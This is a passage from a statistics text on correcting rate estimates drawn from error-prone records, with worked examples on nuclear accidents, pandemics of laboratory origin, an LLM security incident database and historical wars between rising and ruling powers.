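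Correcting for only one of the errors would be misleading. Correcting for false alarms alone gives 18 to 28.5 events, while correcting for missing events alone gives 33 to 60, and these ranges do not overlap. Similarly, Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020) argue in *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* that considering each bias in a medical study separately can understate or overstate their combined effect.

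With only a few dozen cases, false alarms are easier to correct than missing events, because an analyst can investigate every event on the list but not events missing from it. A forecast of how many events the same database will record next year needs no correction, as long as the database's errors stay the same.

### Finding the error rates

The most direct way to measure errors is to check a sample of cases. Wu and colleagues describe research on cancer in Hiroshima and Nagasaki that relied mostly on death certificates but also had autopsies for some of the deaths. If autopsies find m deaths from cancer and the certificates had labelled w of them correctly, a uniform prior on the probability that a certificate detects a cancer death gives a Beta(w + 1, m − w + 1) posterior. With 15 correct certificates out of 20, the 90% credible interval for that probability is still wide, from 56% to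 87%.

If there is no reliable check, several people can classify each case independently. In *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification*, Evans, Guttman and colleagues simulated 20 patients, each examined by ten doctors. The true chance of being sick was 12%. Each doctor missed 5% of sick patients and wrongly diagnosed 20% of healthy ones, so a single doctor would have diagnosed 29% of patients as sick. When a condition is rare, even a modest error rate among healthy people can produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

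Because each patient was examined repeatedly, the doctors' error rates can be estimated without knowing for certain who was sick. Two patients were diagnosed as sick nine or ten times, and the other 18 five times or fewer. If only those two were sick, the doctors were right in 19 of 20 diagnoses for them and wrong in 36 of 180 for the rest. The estimated error rates are therefore 5% for sick patients and 20% for healthy ones, which match the true values.

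The method works because the doctors made their mistakes independently. But historians who classify the same war from the same unreliable chronicle will make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the record look more accurate than it is.

Comparing two lists can give an estimate of how many events are missing. Suppose one list has 30 real events, another has 20, and 12 are on both. The first list contains 12 of the second list's 20, which suggests that it contains about 60% of all events and that the total is about 50. This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. Famous events tend to appear on every list, which makes the estimate too low. Neither the Guardian's list of nuclear accidents nor Benjamin Sovacool's counted the fuel damage at Saint-Laurent as a core melt, although Thomas Cochran did. Yet the two lists contained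 exactly the same core melts, so comparing them would suggest that none were missing.

When no such evidence exists, an analyst has to rely on informative priors. Bratcher and Stamey (2002), in *Estimation of Poisson Rates with Misclassified Counts*, developed Bayesian estimates for counts with both false positives and false negatives, and found little earlier research on the problem. In the example of 30 recorded events, if every value in each range is equally likely and the two errors are independent, there is a 90% probability that the true number lies between about 23 and 48, again before allowing for chance. This is narrower than the range of 20 to 57 because both errors are unlikely to be at their extremes together.

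Wu and colleagues compared these approaches on simulated lung cancer deaths. The simulated certificates missed a quarter of the lung cancers and wrongly attributed a fifth of other deaths to lung cancer. They used each approach to estimate the effect of an exposure on the death rate. The true effect was 0.5.

| Treatment of the errors | 95% interval for the effect |
| --- | --- |
| An expert's most likely error rates, treated as certain | 0.48 to 0.59 |
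| Priors based on the expert's uncertainty | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Outer limits from the expert's most optimistic and pessimistic rates | 0.41 to 0.69 |

An analysis that ignored the errors gave an interval that did not contain the true value. The priors are a sensible compromise, but the data provided almost no test of them. Wu and colleagues found that the distributions for the error rates were about the same before and after the analysis, even though each of the 32 observations contained between 148 and 613 deaths. An analyst who corrects a record this way should therefore report the priors as prominently as the result.

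### Uneven recording

Errors are more misleading when they differ between places. Sovacool's list has 54 American events, but Rose and Sweeting calculated that about 15 would be expected from the pattern in other countries. Uneven recording may explain the difference. If the true rate was the same everywhere and the American record was complete, the list contains only about a quarter of the events in other countries, and the worldwide rate was more than double the recorded one. But if American reactors really were four times as accident-prone, the list could be complete.

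The list may record accidents unevenly because of how people compiled it. Its damage threshold is the one the US government uses to decide which energy accidents companies must report. Governments also report events of INES level 2 and above to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but those reports are public for only twelve months, so anyone compiling a history later has to rely on what regulators, scientists and journalists chose to publish.

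Rose and Sweeting found that the counts for every country except the United States were compatible with a single rate. This is weak evidence that those countries recorded events equally well, because most had few reactors and therefore wide intervals. It also can't reveal events that all of them missed. A better test would compare serious accidents, which are hard to hide, with minor ones. If the American excess appears only among minor events, better recording is the likelier explanation.

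### Correcting a large database

OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, ranks the main security risks of applications built on large language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared OWASP's expert ranking with a record of 6,639 incidents. Three language models sorted the incidents into 20 categories, and people then checked samples of the results.

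The share of correct labels, or *precision*, ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a system's instructions, to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that such systems search. Lambros and Wilson corrected each category's count for precision and for *recall*, another name for the detection probability:

corrected count = recorded count × precision / recall

If 100 incidents have a label with 13% precision, the label is correct for only 13 of them. If recall is also 13%, the label missed another 87 incidents, and the corrected count is 100 again. Low precision by itself requires a downward correction, and only low recall can raise the count, although Lambros and Wilson write at one point that categories with low precision need large upward corrections.

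Much of the correction depended on assumptions. For harms reported in the news, nobody had measured recall in 16 of the 20 categories, so Lambros and Wilson used a prior with a mean of about 1%. Dividing a count by a recall of 1% multiplies it by 100, so the prior can affect the corrected count far more than the number of incidents does. The precision estimate for one category came from a single checked incident, and its 90% interval was 3% to 78%.

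After these corrections, many categories could have been almost anywhere in the ranking. Prompt injection, which the experts ranked first, came twelfth, with a 90% interval from fourth to eighteenth. So a large record with poorly measured errors can be less informative than a small one that someone has checked.

The model could not resolve unclear categories either. For example, a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation could count as misinformation, as deliberate abuse of AI or as an attack that evades a safety filter through images. Human reviewers also found such cases hard to classify, so having them check more labels does not help unless they have a clear rule.

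### Two pandemics of uncertain origin

The cause of some events is unknown. For example, an analyst estimating the rate of pandemics that begin with a laboratory accident has two prominent candidates, but it is not certain that either began this way.

The influenza virus that spread from China and the Soviet Union in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. A virus that had circulated among people for 27 years would have changed much more, so the most likely explanation is that someone had kept it frozen. It could have escaped in a laboratory accident or come from a trial of a live vaccine that contained poorly weakened virus. It is therefore uncertain whether the pandemic belongs in a count of laboratory accidents, but the argument for including it is much stronger if the count covers any pandemic caused by research, including vaccine trials.

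Official assessments of COVID-19's origin still conflicted in 2026. The World Health Organization's panel of 27 experts concluded in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggested an animal origin. WHO (2025) added that all hypotheses remained open, and that China had not shared genetic sequences from early patients or details of biosafety at laboratories in Wuhan. Twenty-three of the panel members restated their conclusion in *Nature*. Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues (2026), in *COVID's origins*, wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin but that certainty was impossible without more data.

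American intelligence agencies have never agreed on the origin of COVID-19. According to IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* (2026), the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, while the National Intelligence Council and four other agencies favoured a natural origin. The CIA moved to the laboratory explanation in January 2025, with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the change did not result from new intelligence.

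The US government's public statements are much firmer than these assessments. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) calls a leak the "true origins" of Covid-19. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) said that research in Wuhan was "now widely viewed" as the source of a leak, in a release listed in its *Press Releases 2026* (2026). But a 2020 assessment published with that release gave equal weight to a leak and a natural origin.

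The agencies share much of their evidence, so their conclusions are not independent, and treating a split of three against five as a probability of 3/8 would be a mistake. "Low confidence" also describes the quality of the evidence, not a particular probability.

The analyst can still calculate what each possible count would imply. The table uses the 75 years from 1951 to 2025. Starting in 1977 would raise the estimate simply because the first candidate happened that year. The last column uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives a usable forecast even when the count is zero.

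| Cases | Estimated rate per year | 95% Garwood interval | Chance of at least one in the next ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 4.9% | 6% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.03% to 7.4% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.3% to 9.6% | 27% |

The ten-year forecast changes more than fourfold depending on whether these two pandemics came from laboratory accidents, but the upper limit on the rate only doubles. A government that plans for the upper limit would therefore have reason to take such accidents seriously even if neither pandemic came from one. All three rows count each year equally, although far more laboratories work with dangerous viruses now than in the 1950s. If the risk grows with the amount of research, the current rate is higher than these averages.

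### Weighting a case by its probability

An analyst can give each case a probability that it belongs in the count, instead of choosing a row. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability of a laboratory accident is 60% for the 1977 influenza and 30% for COVID-19. The expected count is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. If the two origins are independent, the probability that neither was an accident is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%, the probability that both were is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, and the probability that exactly one was is the remaining 54%.

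The analyst then averages the results for the three counts, using these probabilities as weights:

0.28 × 6% + 0.54 × 17% + 0.18 × 27% ≈ 16%

Putting 0.9 into the formula as if it were the count gives almost the same forecast but too narrow a distribution for the rate, because the true count cannot be 0.9. Uncertainty about the labels adds the sum of p(1 − p) to the variance of the count, where p is each case's probability of being real. Here it adds 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45, which raises the standard deviation of the rate from 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points a year.

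Independent doubts about individual cases matter even less in a larger record. With 20 certain cases and ten that each have a 50% chance of being real, the expected count is 25, and the doubts add 2.5 to the variance, which widens the interval by only about 5%. If the ten doubts all depended on one disputed rule, the interval would widen far more, because either all ten cases would count or none would.

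Estimating a rate from experts' probabilities about uncertain cases can be circular. Suppose natural pandemics begin four times a century. If laboratory accidents cause one pandemic a century, a new pandemic has a 20% chance of coming from a laboratory before anyone investigates it. If they cause one in a thousand years, the chance is about 2%. Evidence that is twice as likely under a laboratory origin raises the probability to 33% in the first case and to about 5% in the second. An expert who says "33%" has therefore already assumed a rate of laboratory-caused pandemics, and an analyst who uses that figure to estimate the rate counts the assumption twice.

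It is better to ask experts how strongly the evidence about a case favours one origin over the other. Let r be that ratio, which was 2 in the example, and let ν be the rate of natural pandemics. Each uncertain case then multiplies the prior for the laboratory rate λ by

rλ + ν

and an exposure of T years multiplies it by exp(−λT), as in the ordinary Poisson calculation. When r is very large, the case counts fully as a laboratory accident. When r is zero, it has no effect on the estimate of λ. The assumption about the laboratory rate now enters only once, through the prior, where readers can see it and try another.

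### Catastrophes that leave no observers

The worst events might be missing from every record because nobody would have survived to write them down. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom made this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) and concluded that estimates based on the past can understate the risk of human extinction.

Suppose half of 100 Earth-like planets suffer a catastrophe that kills everyone nine times out of ten. The other 50 escape it, and about five of those it strikes survive. Historians on the 55 remaining planets would find the catastrophe in the past of only 9% of them, although its true probability was 50%. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, surviving historians would find no cases of it on their own planets.

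The main objection is that survival is evidence of a lower risk. If only a tenth of the planets had suffered the catastrophe, 91 would have survivors instead of 55. For an event that occurs at rate λ and always kills everyone, the probability of surviving T years is exp(−λT), which is also the Poisson probability of recording no events in that time. The usual estimate therefore needs no correction.

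Defenders of the argument reply that survival is not evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example counts against this reply. A prisoner who survives fifty shots could not have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. The dispute continues because philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

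The answer hardly matters for most of the records in earlier sections, since reactor accidents and laboratory infections leave nearly all potential observers alive. Even if the argument is right, survivors' records would underrepresent a pandemic that killed 1% of humanity by at most about 1%, and a nuclear war that killed half of humanity by at most half. The effect becomes large only for events that kill almost everyone. For natural events of that kind, there is sometimes a record that does not depend on human survival, such as asteroid craters on the Moon.

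## Bounds and averages when classification disputes stay open

Suppose the earlier record of 36 events, 12 of them disputed, covers one century, and no further research will settle the disputes. The count is between 24 and 36, so the estimated rate is between 0.24 and 0.36 a year. These limits are *identification bounds*, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data while a question about the data is unresolved.

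The bounds do not allow for chance. The 95% Garwood intervals in the earlier table are 15.4 to 35.7 for 24 events and 25.2 to 49.8 for 36. To allow for both chance and the disputes, an analyst can use the lowest and highest of these limits, 15.4 and 49.8.

### Partial identification

Economists call a quantity *partially identified* if even unlimited data could only narrow it to a range. The rate in this example is partially identified because a longer record would add new disputes along with new cases.

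Statisticians often respond to suspect data by looking for an estimate that errors hardly affect. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, questioned this approach. If the data cannot determine a single value, they argued, it is more natural to estimate the bounds. They had derived bounds for a share of cases in an earlier version, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992). If the recorded share is q and at most a fraction e of the entries are wrong, the true share lies between

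q − e and q + e

or between 0 and 1 where these limits go further. In the record of 36, every entry is listed as an event, so q is 1. At most a third of the entries are wrong, so e is 1/3. The true share is therefore between two-thirds and 1, which gives 24 to 36 events again.

A stronger assumption gives narrower bounds. If errors occur independently of what really happened, the limits are (q − e)/(1 − e) and q/(1 − e), with the same cap at 1. Both limits are then 1 for the record of 36, so every disputed case would count. But this result assumes that the disputed cases are just like the agreed ones. People usually dispute a case because it is different, so this assumption is harder to believe than the weaker ones, even though it removes all the uncertainty. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, makes the general point that every inference needs assumptions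 as well as data.

### Covering the whole range or only the true value

The envelope of 15.4 to 49.8 has at least a 95% chance of containing the expected counts under both the narrow and the broad rule. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) proposed a shorter interval that only has to contain the true value, wherever it lies between those two counts.

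Their interval is shorter because the true value cannot be close to both ends of the range at once. Suppose the expected count is 24 under the narrow rule and 36 under the broad one, and the narrow rule is correct. The upper limit comes from the broad count, so it would fall below 24 only if that count were 15 or less, which has a probability of less than one in 10,000. Nearly all the risk of error is at the lower limit, which can therefore use the whole 5% allowance instead of half of it. The same reasoning applies to the upper limit if the broad rule is correct. The interval therefore uses a one-sided 95% limit at each end:

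lower limit = ½ χ²(0.05; 48) = 16.5

upper limit = ½ χ²(0.95; 74) = 47.5

This method fails when very few cases are disputed, because the true value is then close to both ends of the range and the interval can miss it on either side. Coverage could fall to 90%. Imbens and Manski correct this by gradually returning to the ordinary two-sided interval as the range narrows. In this example, the range is about two standard deviations wide, so the correction is negligible. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, later found that their general proof relied on an unnoticed assumption about how precisely the range's width can be estimated, which matters most when the range might be very narrow.

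The shorter interval suits a dispute about facts, where only one count can be right. When the dispute is about definitions, two committee members may reasonably want to estimate different rates. For each member, the shorter interval has a 95% chance of containing the rate they want, but its chance of containing both rates could be as low as 90%. The envelope is safer for such a committee and only about 11% longer.

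### Averaging over the disputes

Some users need one estimate instead of a range. If each disputed case has a 50% chance of counting, the average count is 24 + 6 = 30. The uncertainty around this average depends on whether the disputes are connected.

The total variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance due to chance + variance of the count due to the disputes

With the Jeffreys prior, a count of k gives a distribution for the expected count whose mean and variance are both k + ½. The first part of the variance is therefore 30.5. If there were 30 cases and none were disputed, the expected count would have a standard deviation of √30.5, or about 5.5.

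If the 12 disputes are independent, each adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the count, as the two pandemics of uncertain origin did. With p = ½, each adds ¼, for a total of 3. If a single question settles all 12, the count is either 24 or 36. Both are six away from the average of 30, so the disputes add 6² = 36 to the variance. In general, a question that settles g cases adds g²/4 when p = ½.

| How the disputes are connected | Variance due to disputes | Total variance | Standard deviation |
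| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disputes, 30 certain cases | 0 | 30.5 | 5.5 |
| 12 separate questions | 3 | 33.5 | 5.8 |
| Three questions, each settling four cases | 12 | 42.5 | 6.5 |
| One question settling all 12 | 36 | 66.5 | 8.2 |

The 95% credible interval for the expected count is about 20 to 43 with separate questions and about 17 to 47 with a single question. The second interval is almost the same as Imbens and Manski's because each rule has a weight of one half, so the most extreme 2.5% at either end of the averaged distribution is the most extreme 5% under one rule.

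Connections between disputes matter more in a larger record. With 240 agreed cases and 120 disputed ones, the standard deviation is about 18 if the disputes are separate and 62 if they all depend on one question. Disputes about definitions are often connected, as when analysts disagree about whether to count experimental reactors. An analyst who treats such cases as independent will be far too confident.

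People who classify the cases may also make the same mistakes, as historians might if they rely on the same chronicle. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) study an extreme version of this problem, in which several language models label the same items. The models learn from overlapping data, so their errors may be correlated in any way. Without outside evidence of the models' accuracy, the true share of positive items could be anything from 0 to 100%, no matter how many models are used.

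Even limited evidence of accuracy narrows this range a great deal. If a panel accepts a share v of the cases, recognises at least a share a of the real ones and rejects at least a share b of the others, the true share lies between

(v + b − 1)/b and v/a

Suppose a panel accepts 30 of the 36 events, recognises at least 90% of real ones and rejects at least 80% of the others. Then between 28.5 and 33.3 of the events are real, ignoring sampling error, even if the panel's members share all their mistakes. Recording how each member voted also helps, because some are more accurate than others. When Chen and colleagues used each model's own accuracy on a set of possibly toxic texts, the range was about half as wide as when they used only the number of votes. But all of this requires cases with a right answer, so nobody can measure a panel's accuracy on questions such as whether an experimental reactor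 ought to count.

### What an average over definitions means

The main argument against averaging over definitions is that the average is not the rate of any defined event. If the narrow rule gives 24 events a century and the broad one gives 36, the average is 30, which neither rule gives. A forecast of 30 for the next century is also hard to test, because whoever checks it will have to choose a rule, and the forecast will probably be too high under the narrow rule and too low under the broad one.

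An average makes sense if a decision depends on both definitions. Suppose an insurer has sold a policy that clearly covers events like the 24 agreed ones, and a court has an even chance of ruling that it also covers events like the disputed 12. The insurer can base its premium on an expected 30 claims a century, but its reserves should allow for the 36 it would expect under the broad ruling.

A weight can also represent harm instead of probability. If each disputed event did half as much damage as an agreed one, the century's total damage was equivalent to 24 + 12 × ½ = 30 full events. This matches the insurer's number but involves no doubt about definitions. Chance alone gives a variance of 24 + 12 × ¼ = 27 and a standard deviation of 5.2, well below the 8.2 for a single unresolved question. An analyst who reports "30" should explain what the weights mean.

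### Who sets the weights

Experts on the events are the right people to judge how likely a disputed claim is to be true. They have less authority over definitions, because the right definition depends on the purpose of the estimate. The insurer needs a lawyer's opinion of how the court will rule, not a historian's view of what deserves to be called a war. A government planning for casualties should weight events by the harm they cause, which is partly a political judgement.

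Let w be the weight on the broad rule, so that the average count is 24 + 12w. If one expert sets w at 0.2 and another at 0.8, their estimates are 26.4 and 33.6. Averaging the two weights gives 0.5 and an estimate of 30, the same as if both experts had been undecided, so the average does not show that they disagree strongly.

Finding the weight at which the decision would change is more useful. A government that wants an emergency stockpile if it expects more than 28 events a century should build one if w is above one third. At that threshold, the two experts disagree about the decision as well as the weight, and the government has to choose between their reasons. If the threshold were 25 events, w would only have to exceed one twelfth, and both experts would support the stockpile.

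As with the classification rule, nobody with a stake in the result should set the weights after seeing it. Changing w from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the estimate by more than a quarter, and no amount of data can prove either value wrong.

### Recomputing under every defensible rule

An analyst can also recompute the estimate under every defensible set of rules and show all the results. The psychologist Sara Steegen and colleagues named this approach *multiverse analysis* in 2016. Its main advantage is that readers can see which choices change the answer.

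If the 12 disputed cases can be settled separately, there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to settle them but only 13 possible event counts. If three questions each settle four of the cases, there are eight combinations of answers. One gives 24 events, three give 28, three give 32 and one gives 36.

These frequencies depend on how the analyst divided up the questions, so they can't be treated as probabilities or used to conclude that the answer is probably 28 or 32. If one question settled all 12 cases, neither answer would be possible.

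A multiverse analysis can also give indefensible sets of rules as much space as good ones. For example, combining choices mechanically might produce a set that counts accidents in military reactors but leaves out those reactors' operating time. To prevent this, the analyst can require a written reason for each set and remove sets that contradict themselves. This brings back some judgement, but readers can see what the analyst removed and why.

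### Twelve wars in sixteen contests

The figure of 12 wars in 16 contests comes from a project led by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. He uses the term "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, and applies it to China and the United States. The term refers to the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

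The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, published by Allison's research centre at Harvard, describes the 16 contests. Four ended without war:

- Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century
- Britain and the United States in the early twentieth century
- the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War
- Britain and France with Germany since the 1990s

The share of wars is therefore 75%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval given earlier is 48% to 93%. Allison wrote in the *Atlantic* that, judging by the historical record, a war between China and the United States was "more likely than not". If the true chance of war were 50%, at least 12 of 16 contests would end in war only 3.8% of the time. The record gives Allison's statement some support if the list is right and the contests are independent.

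Allison has also declined to defend the list as statistics. In an appendix to his book, quoted in Hanania's *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, he agrees that the list is too small to support claims about laws and says the purpose was not to "create a data set for statisticians". Hanania objects that an author who presents numbers cannot exempt them from statistical standards. The objection is fair, because "more likely than not" is a claim about probability.

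### How the project chose its cases

The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that the project started from well-known general histories and noted every contest they described between major rising and ruling powers. It compared these descriptions with leading accounts of each case, and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements among historians. The project counted a conflict as a war only if it caused at least 1,000 deaths a year.

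The centre says it avoided selection bias by looking for the "entire universe of cases" instead of a sample. That holds only if the list is complete. Historians probably write more about rivalries that ended in war than about those that faded away, so the list is more likely to be missing peaceful contests. Adding one would lower the share of cases that ended in war by 4.4 percentage points, while adding a missing war would raise it by only 1.5.

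The centre also acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of national power. The project therefore has no numerical test for whether a state was "rising" or "ruling", and an outsider cannot easily check whether a contest belongs on the list.

In 2025, students and faculty at New York University applied the Harvard project's method to the same literature and found 21 cases instead of 16. They note that the Harvard project never formally defined its two main terms, which is probably one reason for the difference. Two groups that apply a precise rule to the same literature should produce nearly the same list.

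The counting unit is also unclear. The Second World War counts as two cases, Germany's challenge in Europe and Japan's in the Pacific. Yet four wars between Britain and France from 1689 to 1763 count as only one case, as do Japan's wars with China in 1894 and Russia in 1904. The Belfer Center says that six wars since 1816 meet its criteria. The list also has six cases since then that ended in war, but the totals match only because combining Japan's two earlier wars into one case offsets splitting the Second World War into two.

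Even the outcome of a case can be disputed. Portugal fought Castile, the largest part of what became Spain, from 1475 to 1479. In a footnote, the Belfer Center classifies this war as an attempt to inherit Castile rather than a reaction to its growing power. With that war set aside, the contest between Portugal and Spain counts as peaceful because the two later divided their overseas claims by treaty.

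### Challenges to particular cases

The political scientist Steve Chan has published the most detailed criticisms of the list. In *More Than One Trap* (2018), Chan asks why Britain and France count as ruling powers in the 1990s, when the United States had long been dominant. Chan argues that if Germany's peaceful rise past them belongs on the list, so does China's peaceful economic rise past Japan, Russia, Britain and France. Adding these four contests gives 12 wars in 20 cases.

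Chan also doubts that Japan was close to matching American power in 1941, when its leaders knew that the United States was eight or nine times stronger. In earlier research on power shifts, A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler required a challenger to have at least 80% of its rival's power. That threshold would exclude this case, leaving 11 wars in 15 cases.

In a 2019 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Chan added that the list includes Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs but omits Prussia's challenge to Austria, which led to war in 1866. Chan also suggested adding Japan's peaceful economic rise past Britain, France and the Soviet Union. Chan mistakenly wrote that the Crimean War is missing, but it is the eighth case on the list.

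Another challenge would raise the share of wars. Jack Levy, reviewing Chan's later book in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), discusses a theory in which a rising power is dangerous mainly if it is dissatisfied with the international order. The United States was arguably satisfied with the order Britain had created. If the rule required dissatisfaction, the peaceful contest between them would not count, and the list would have 12 wars in 15 cases.

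Chan also notes that wars can happen without a power shift, as when China and the United States fought in Korea. Levy replies that a power shift could still make war much more likely. Testing this would require a comparison with similar rivals whose relative power was stable. The list contains no such rivals, so even if the 75% figure is correct, it does not show how much a power shift raises the risk of war.

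### Recounting the contests

Reclassifying a reactor accident changes the number of events but usually not the exposure. Adding or removing a contest always changes the number of contests, and also the number of wars if the contest ended in one. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

| List | Wars | Contests | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belfer Center's list | 12 | 16 | 75% | 48% to 93% |
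| Portugal and Spain counted as a war | 13 | 16 | 81% | 54% to 96% |
| Britain and the United States removed | 12 | 15 | 80% | 52% to 96% |
| Prussia and Austria added | 13 | 17 | 76% | 50% to 93% |
| Second World War as one contest | 11 | 15 | 73% | 45% to 92% |
| Two dynastic contests removed | 10 | 14 | 71% | 42% to 92% |
| NYU's list without dynastic contests | 12 | 18 | 67% | 41% to 87% |
| China's four peaceful rises added | 12 | 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
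| Japan's three peaceful rises also added | 12 | 23 | 52% | 31% to 73% |

The two rows about dynastic contests come from NYU, which removed rivalries driven mainly by royal succession or religion because they are poor guides to relations between China and the United States. It removed two from Harvard's list and three from its own.

The estimates run from 52% to 81%, a narrower range than the interval for any single list. With so few contests, chance is the larger source of uncertainty. But the disputes also affect how well the data support Allison's claim that war is more likely than not. If the true chance of war were 50%, 12 or more wars would occur 25% of the time in 20 contests, compared with 3.8% of the time in 16.

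A small multiverse analysis shows which disputes matter most. The four yes-or-no questions are whether to treat the Second World War as one contest, remove the two dynastic contests, remove Germany's rise since the 1990s, and add China's four peaceful rises. They give 16 combinations. The four that exclude Germany but include China are hard to defend, because if Britain and France were no longer ruling powers when Germany overtook them, they were not ruling powers when China did. Removing those four leaves 12.

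The share of wars is between 69% and 80% in the eight combinations that exclude China's rises, and between 53% and 60% in the four that include them. The question about China therefore matters more than the other three together, and researchers should try to settle it first.

The project could arguably include Germany but not China. The Belfer Center says British and French leaders feared that a reunified Germany would dominate Europe. A rule that counts only contests in which the established power feared displacement could include that one and leave out China's economic rise past Britain. But the project's researchers would have to write this rule down and apply it to every other case, including contests that no general history mentions because nobody feared displacement.

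If China's four rises are added, the rate also depends on whether they count as independent cases. They may not be independent, because they involve the same rising power in roughly the same decades, just as the three meltdowns at Fukushima were linked by one tsunami. Counting them as one contest gives 12 wars in 17 cases, or 71%, close to the original figure. Chan raises the same problem for wars, since Britain's decision to fight Germany in 1914 depended on Germany's decision to invade France. The intervals in the table don't account for such connections and are probably too narrow.

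NYU considers the contests since 1945 the most relevant to China and the United States, because nuclear weapons and economic interdependence have changed how states compete. Harvard's list has only two from this period, both peaceful. With no wars in two contests, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the chance of war is 78%. Adding China's four rises as separate contests lowers the limit to 39%, but adding them as one lowers it only to 63%.

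## Testing whether rate estimates are calibrated

An estimated rate is a forecast that is hard to check, because the event may not happen again for decades. An analyst can calculate how probable the existing record would be if the estimate were right, and can state beforehand which future records would contradict it. These tests often have little statistical power. An analyst can instead test the method or the forecaster on more frequent events.

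### The Reactor Safety Study

The worldwide record suggests that the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was far too optimistic. Its estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies only a 0.7% probability of four or more accidents in Rose and Sweeting's 14,766 reactor-years.

Other records fit the estimate better. The study analysed American light-water reactors, which had one core damage accident in 3,840 reactor-years. Under the estimate, the expected number of accidents is 0.19, and the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.19), or about 17%.

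A forecast should also be tested only against later events. One of the four accidents, at Chapelcross in 1967, happened before the study. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, puts the world's operating experience at about 1,400 reactor-years by 1977, so roughly 1,000 of them came before the study. Chernobyl came later, but its reactor was of a type the study did not analyse.

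| Record | Accidents expected | Accidents observed | Probability of at least that many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World, to 2011 | 0.74 | 4 | 0.7% |
| World, 1976 to 2011 | 0.69 | 3 | 3% |
| World, 1976 to 2011, without Chernobyl | at most 0.69 | 2 | at most 15% |
| American light-water reactors, to 2013 | 0.19 | 1 | 17% |

The third row gives upper limits because anyone who leaves out Chernobyl should also leave out the operating time of similar reactors.

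The American record is the most relevant but a weak test. Only a second accident would have brought the probability below 5%, and even if the true rate had been ten times the study's estimate, the chance of two or more accidents would have been only 57%.

The result also depends on how confident the forecaster was in the rate. A forecaster with the same average rate but great uncertainty about it, equivalent to the gamma prior with a shape of ½ used earlier, would have given four or more accidents worldwide a probability of about 5% instead of 0.7%. Raju recounts that in 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated after a critical review that it did not consider the study's figures for overall accident risk reliable.

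Sornette and colleagues considered three to five core damage events too few for broad conclusions, so they tested the engineering estimates on the size of losses. They compared the loss curve from those estimates with the losses in Sovacool's 99 events. Events that cost more than a billion dollars had happened about a hundred times as often as the curve implied. This test uses more data, but the comparison is less exact because the 99 events happened in many kinds of nuclear facility, while the curve describes 100 power reactors.

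### Estimates for new reactors

Manufacturers publish much lower estimates for new designs. Raju lists core damage rates of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year for Areva's EPR, 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in India. To test them, Raju counted eight commercial reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years, or six accidents if Fukushima counts as one. With a uniform prior and six accidents, the probability that the true rate is as low as the EPR's figure is 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. With Kaiser's count of three accidents, the probability would still be less than one in a billion.

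This shows that the world's past reactors were less safe than the new designs are supposed to be, but the companies did not claim otherwise. Siu and colleagues object to pooled records in general because reactors are not exchangeable, and that objection is strongest here. They attribute the low estimates for new reactors, which range from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, partly to lessons from earlier risk studies.

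Raju anticipated the objection and let the accident rate fall by up to a factor of 50 as the industry gained experience. This raised the probability for the EPR only to 10⁻¹¹. But the EPR's figure is about 550 times lower than the rate in the record, so capping the fall at a factor of 50 largely rules that figure out in advance. Raju also tried assuming that French reactors were twice as safe as the rest, which is an even smaller adjustment.

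Raju has a better argument about the method behind the figures. The Fukushima complex had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would be about 10⁻¹¹. An estimate of 7 × 10⁻⁷ can be right only if the engineers have missed no common cause of failure that occurs more often than about once in a million years.

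Engineers can test parts of their models more easily than the whole. According to Siu and colleagues, the component failure rates assumed in risk studies generally agreed with operating experience. Estimates for whole safety systems were reasonably consistent with experience for four of the five types compared, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. These checks support the estimates for individual components such as pumps and generators, but a model can get every component right and still omit an event, such as a flood, that disables them at the same time.

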